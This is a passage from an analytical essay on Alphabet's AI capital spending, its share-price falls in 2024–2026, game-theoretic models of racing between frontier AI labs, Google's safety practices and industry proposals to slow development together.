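Porat's reply about the shortage of capacity described the market in October 2026, while Wood had a later market in mind, so both could be right. Porat was more persuasive about what a good return would require. Lake reported her saying that Alphabet has to be valuable enough to customers to increase its revenue and has to deliver compute efficiently. Efficiency would matter even more if Wood were right, since a company with low costs can survive a fall in prices that ruins its competitors.

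Cheap models also need servers, and Google Cloud can rent out its servers to run someone else's model as easily as Gemini. Lower prices may even increase total demand for compute. Alphabet says the number of tokens its models process each month grew more than 300-fold in two years, from 9.7 trillion to 3.2 quadrillion, even as it cut the cost of serving them. But many of those tokens went into free products, and Alphabet's quarterly revenue grew by only about 40% over roughly the same period.

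So Wood's scenario threatens what the servers earn more than how much they are used. Alphabet would have some protection because it rents out servers, but it would lose as a developer of models, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier that depends on Anthropic's payments.

### Pichai's concession to the BBC

Pichai has accepted part of the sceptics' case. In November 2025 he told the BBC that the industry can overshoot in investment cycles like this one and that no company, including Alphabet, would be immune if the AI boom collapsed.

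This does not contradict what he said in 2024, because he compared the consequences of underinvesting and overinvesting and never said overinvesting was unlikely.

Pichai's acknowledgment in the interview that Alphabet would not be immune to a collapse limits his earlier answer, because it implies that the company could not use all of its surplus elsewhere. Part of the surplus would be a loss, and he has not said how large. Less than three months after the interview, Alphabet announced that it would roughly double its capex.

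### What the share price shows

Alphabet's shares fell after all three of these quarterly reports, but each also contained other bad news:

| Date | Fall | News about spending | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 July 2024 | 5% | Quarterly capex nearly double the previous year's | Slower advertising growth |
| 23 July 2026 | Nearly 7% | Higher plan for 2026; first negative free cash flow | Lower profit margin than in the previous quarter |
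| 29 October 2026 | Nearly 13% | Second negative quarter | Slower Search growth; earnings below forecasts |

Spending is the most likely explanation for the fall in July 2026. Revenue beat forecasts by 2.2% (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*), while the new capex plan of $195–205 billion was well above the $187.1 billion analysts expected. Semafor's *Alphabet's free cash flow turns negative* (2026) also pointed to the lack of buybacks and the $40 billion of shares still to be sold, but both result largely from how much cash Alphabet needs.

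The October fall is harder to blame on spending. Alphabet kept its 2026 plan unchanged and spent less in the quarter than analysts had forecast. It earned $2.12 a share when they expected about $3.01, and 55 cents of that shortfall matched a paper loss on its investments. The fall erased more than $500 billion of market value, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). That is about as much as Alphabet's expected capex for 2026 and 2027 combined, so those two years of spending could explain the whole fall only if investors had decided that nearly all of the money was wasted.

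Search probably worried them more. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said Cloud had done its job and "the problem is everything else", citing fears that AI was eating into Google's search business. Advertising pays for much of Alphabet's spending. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, made $39.2 billion of operating income in the third quarter, $12.2 billion less than Alphabet's capex. If Search slows further, Alphabet will have to borrow more, sell more shares or build less.

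Other analysts were more optimistic. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives thought the Cloud results mattered more than the weaker Search figure, and the research firm Morningstar has argued that the returns on AI spending are real. Cloud's profit margin supports their view, but only for equipment already in use.

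## What the argument means for competition at the frontier

In his 2024 answer, Pichai weighed only the risks to Alphabet. He did not mention safety or how Alphabet's spending affects other developers. But being "at the front" depends on where everyone else is. When Meta or OpenAI builds more, Alphabet has to build more to keep the same position, so each company's spending makes underinvesting riskier for its rivals. Decisions that make sense for each company could therefore leave all of them worse off.

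### A two-company example

Suppose two companies each choose between holding back and building heavily, and earn these invented profits:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company holds back | 6 each | Company 2, rival 8 |
| Company builds | Company 8, rival 2 | 4 each |

Each company earns more by building, whatever its rival does. It earns 8 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 4 instead of 2 if the rival builds. So both build and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies have calculated correctly, and each could truthfully tell analysts that underinvesting was the greater risk.

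Now suppose the market grows enough that each company earns 7 when both build. Building is still the better choice, but both companies end up better off than if they had both held back. Since they build in both versions, an outsider can't tell from their spending which version is closer to the truth. Google Cloud's rising profits are some evidence for the second.

Rivals also react to each other more strongly in the growing market. A company that holds back gives up 2 in the first version, whatever its rival does. In the second, it gives up 2 if the rival also holds back and 5 if the rival builds.

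This pressure probably explains only part of the boom. In the newsvendor example, if rivals' spending raised the cost of shortage from four times the cost of excess to nine times, the best capacity would rise by only 9%. Alphabet's quarterly capex almost quadrupled in two years. Unless Alphabet had far too little capacity in 2024, its forecast of demand must have risen a lot too.

Suppose that in the growing-market version, each company that builds adds an expected loss of 1 to both companies, from accidents or a public backlash. If both build, each now earns 5, less than the 6 from joint restraint, yet building is still the better choice for each. If the added loss is 3 instead, each company prefers to hold back if its rival does, but builds if it expects the rival to build. The table doesn't include harm to anyone else.

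AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that people who favour racing towards it see a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that they overestimate the prize and underestimate the risks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, even a selfish developer should hold back.

### What formal models add about safety

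The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus "enmity", a measure of how much a team minds losing.

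When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety and winning. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

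If two teams' capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with full enmity and 42% with half that enmity. With full enmity, each team can expect a sixth of the prize, compared with half if both took full care. These results depend heavily on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 instead, the chance of disaster with full enmity falls to 23%.

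The model does not include capital spending. If spending adds to capability, its effect on safety depends on who spends. A leader that extends its lead can take more care, while a follower that catches up leaves the leader less room to do so. Google was trying to catch up in coding in 2026, so its spending there could reduce safety.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found something similar among human players. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game can't reproduce a company's lawyers, regulators or reputation, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

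Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also assume a single winner-take-all race and a disaster that ruins everyone. In cloud computing, though, Google can come second and still earn billions. Careless developers may also hurt mainly themselves. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers spend more and move more slowly, but unsafe ones risk a setback that wipes out their own gains. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover a product is unsafe and abandon it.

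Suppose, in that later model, that cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster. It then wins 60% of the market against a safe rival instead of half. If safety costs 5% of the market's value, cutting corners is more profitable in each round unless the chance of exposure is above 25%. This ignores any extra prize for finishing first. If cutting corners makes a developer three times as fast, the threshold rises to 40%.

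Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia appeal to this kind of discipline. In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that AI companies faced "significant liability" for harm, and Huang said that market forces were enough without new laws, according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Their arguments are most persuasive for faults that customers can see. The threat of a lawsuit does much less to prevent a rare catastrophe, or harm from a model that a lab uses internally and has not released.

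Researchers disagree about whether openness between rivals helps. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the more teams know about each other's capabilities, the greater the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The newer result seems more relevant to an agreement between labs, because each would need to know whether the others were complying.

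### Signs of pressure

Zuckerberg has made Pichai's argument more bluntly than Pichai has. He told Bloomberg in July 2024 that many companies might be overbuilding, but that those who fell behind would be out of position in the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that underinvesting was the greater risk. Gerut reported that in January 2026 Meta announced capex of $115–135 billion for the year, nearly double the previous year's. A week later Pichai announced that Alphabet would also nearly double its capex, and described "a very, very relentless innovation cadence".

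By July 2026 analysts worried that Google was too slow. Its next Pro model was months behind schedule, and OpenAI and Anthropic were winning over software developers, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*. Ross Sandler, who in 2024 had asked whether the industry was about to overbuild, now asked about the "AI model kind of war" and how Google could release models faster.

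Pichai replied that Google would pick up the pace, with releases almost every month. In the transcript from Alphabet (2026), he also said that the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models" and that Google was training one, Gemini 4. He conceded that Google had to improve at coding.

This is mixed evidence for Pichai's claim about the harm of falling behind. Google lost ground with developers, which is harder to reconcile with his 2024 remark that models were converging. But Google Cloud was still growing rapidly, so being behind in one important area was far from ruinous.

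Google's earlier gains had also put pressure on OpenAI, leading it to declare a "code red", according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*. Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the magazine, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will."

### Google's safety work

Competition has affected how Google releases its models, though it is harder to show that competition has made the models less safe. In January 2023, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google planned to recalibrate how much risk it would accept when releasing AI, according to an internal presentation.

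In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. It published one about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental and said it had tested the model. Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the faster launches were part of an effort to keep up with the industry. The late model card doesn't mean that Google skipped tests, but outsiders couldn't check them while people were already using the model.

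Competition also has not always had the expected effect. Google delayed its Pro model by months in 2026 while investors complained, although the reason may have been performance rather than safety. In 2024 Google DeepMind let outside testers turn down or switch off its models' safety filters. The online commentary *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about the Anthropic model of that name, contrasted this with the shallower access Anthropic seemed to have given the British government's testers.

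Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out the dangerous capabilities the company looks for in its models and the protections each would require. The February 2025 version says that certain protections do much less for society unless other developers adopt them too, and that Google's own adoption may depend on whether they do. There is a reasonable case for this condition, since guarding one model against theft achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable one elsewhere. But if every developer sets the same condition, each can delay its protections until the others act.

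### How much of the spending feeds the race?

Much of Alphabet's capex pays for servers that answer customers' requests, and a server that handles Search queries does little to speed up development of the next model. Pichai said in July that the chips Google used for cloud customers were mainly running models for them. But the same chips can often be used for both training and serving models, and Ashkenazi's split between servers and other equipment doesn't show how much spending goes to each use.

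In July, Pichai said Google's "first priority" was the compute it needed to compete at the frontier. He went further in a podcast interview in October. According to 龙's Chinese-language report on the interview, *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, he said that frontier compute was not negotiable and that Google Cloud was giving up short-term revenue to make room for it.

This weakens the claim that the spending is mostly for customers, but it also means a moderate cut in capex might not slow Gemini much. If DeepMind gets its compute first, cloud customers would probably bear most of the cut. Anthropic is one of those customers, so some of the capacity Alphabet builds for them goes to a rival frontier developer.

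In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

If Kaplan is right, a company's capex is a poor measure of how hard it is competing, and Alphabet could spend $200 billion a year without pulling ahead. But he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to test new algorithms. Pichai's remark about larger base models also suggests that, for Google at least, scale still mattered a lot in 2026.

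Another defence of spending is that a developer at the front can do more for safety. It may see dangerous abilities earlier, and governments and rivals are more likely to listen to it. The Armstrong model gives this some support, because a team with a secure lead can be careful without falling behind. But every developer can use this argument to justify trying to lead, even though they can't all succeed.

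Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly gave Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. According to the commentary on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this was never a firm public commitment. By 2026, Anthropic was one of the companies Google was trying to catch.

### Proposals to slow down together

Many people inside the labs think that no company will slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Google employees were among the early signers. The signers aren't a representative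 sample, but they know their employers' incentives well.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and within hours Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Hassabis backed him. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, also quoted Amodei on the plan's main limit, which is that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China.

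Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. If other companies joined one without Meta, they would be in the same position as the company that holds back alone in the two-company example, at least in markets where they compete with Meta.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, more specifically proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards other training methods.

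This dispute matters because any agreement has to make cheating unprofitable. In the first version of the two-company example, a company gains 2 by breaking a joint promise to hold back. If it expected a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be more than 4. If the measure is easy to game, the chance of being caught is lower, so the penalty has to be higher.

Hassabis has moved towards coordination over several years. He refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought a pause would need the whole world to take part and someone to monitor it. In February 2026, the BBC asked him whether he could slow development, and he said Google could contribute but was only one participant (Malay Mail, 2026).

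In July, Demis Hassabis wrote that developers were "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and weren't giving themselves enough time to get safety right. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis wanted it running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

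One critic, in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, doubted that such a body could verify or enforce a slowdown, and pointed out that tests before release may miss the risks of models that labs use internally. The second objection is especially relevant to Google, because Pichai said in October that its own developers were getting much more done with Gemini 4.

Pichai has talked more about standards than about speed. In the October interview he said AI needs something like accounting rules and independent auditors, and that the industry had to work towards them. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, said the same month that AI capabilities should not outrun risk management (Kanchwala, 2026, *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'*), but neither his remark nor Pichai's commits Google to slowing down.

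A credible agreement to slow frontier AI development would weaken part of Pichai's 2024 argument, because Alphabet would lose less by slowing if its rivals slowed too. The agreement would affect customers' demand for existing models much less. Alphabet could therefore support slower frontier development, as Hassabis does, and still want most of the servers it has ordered.
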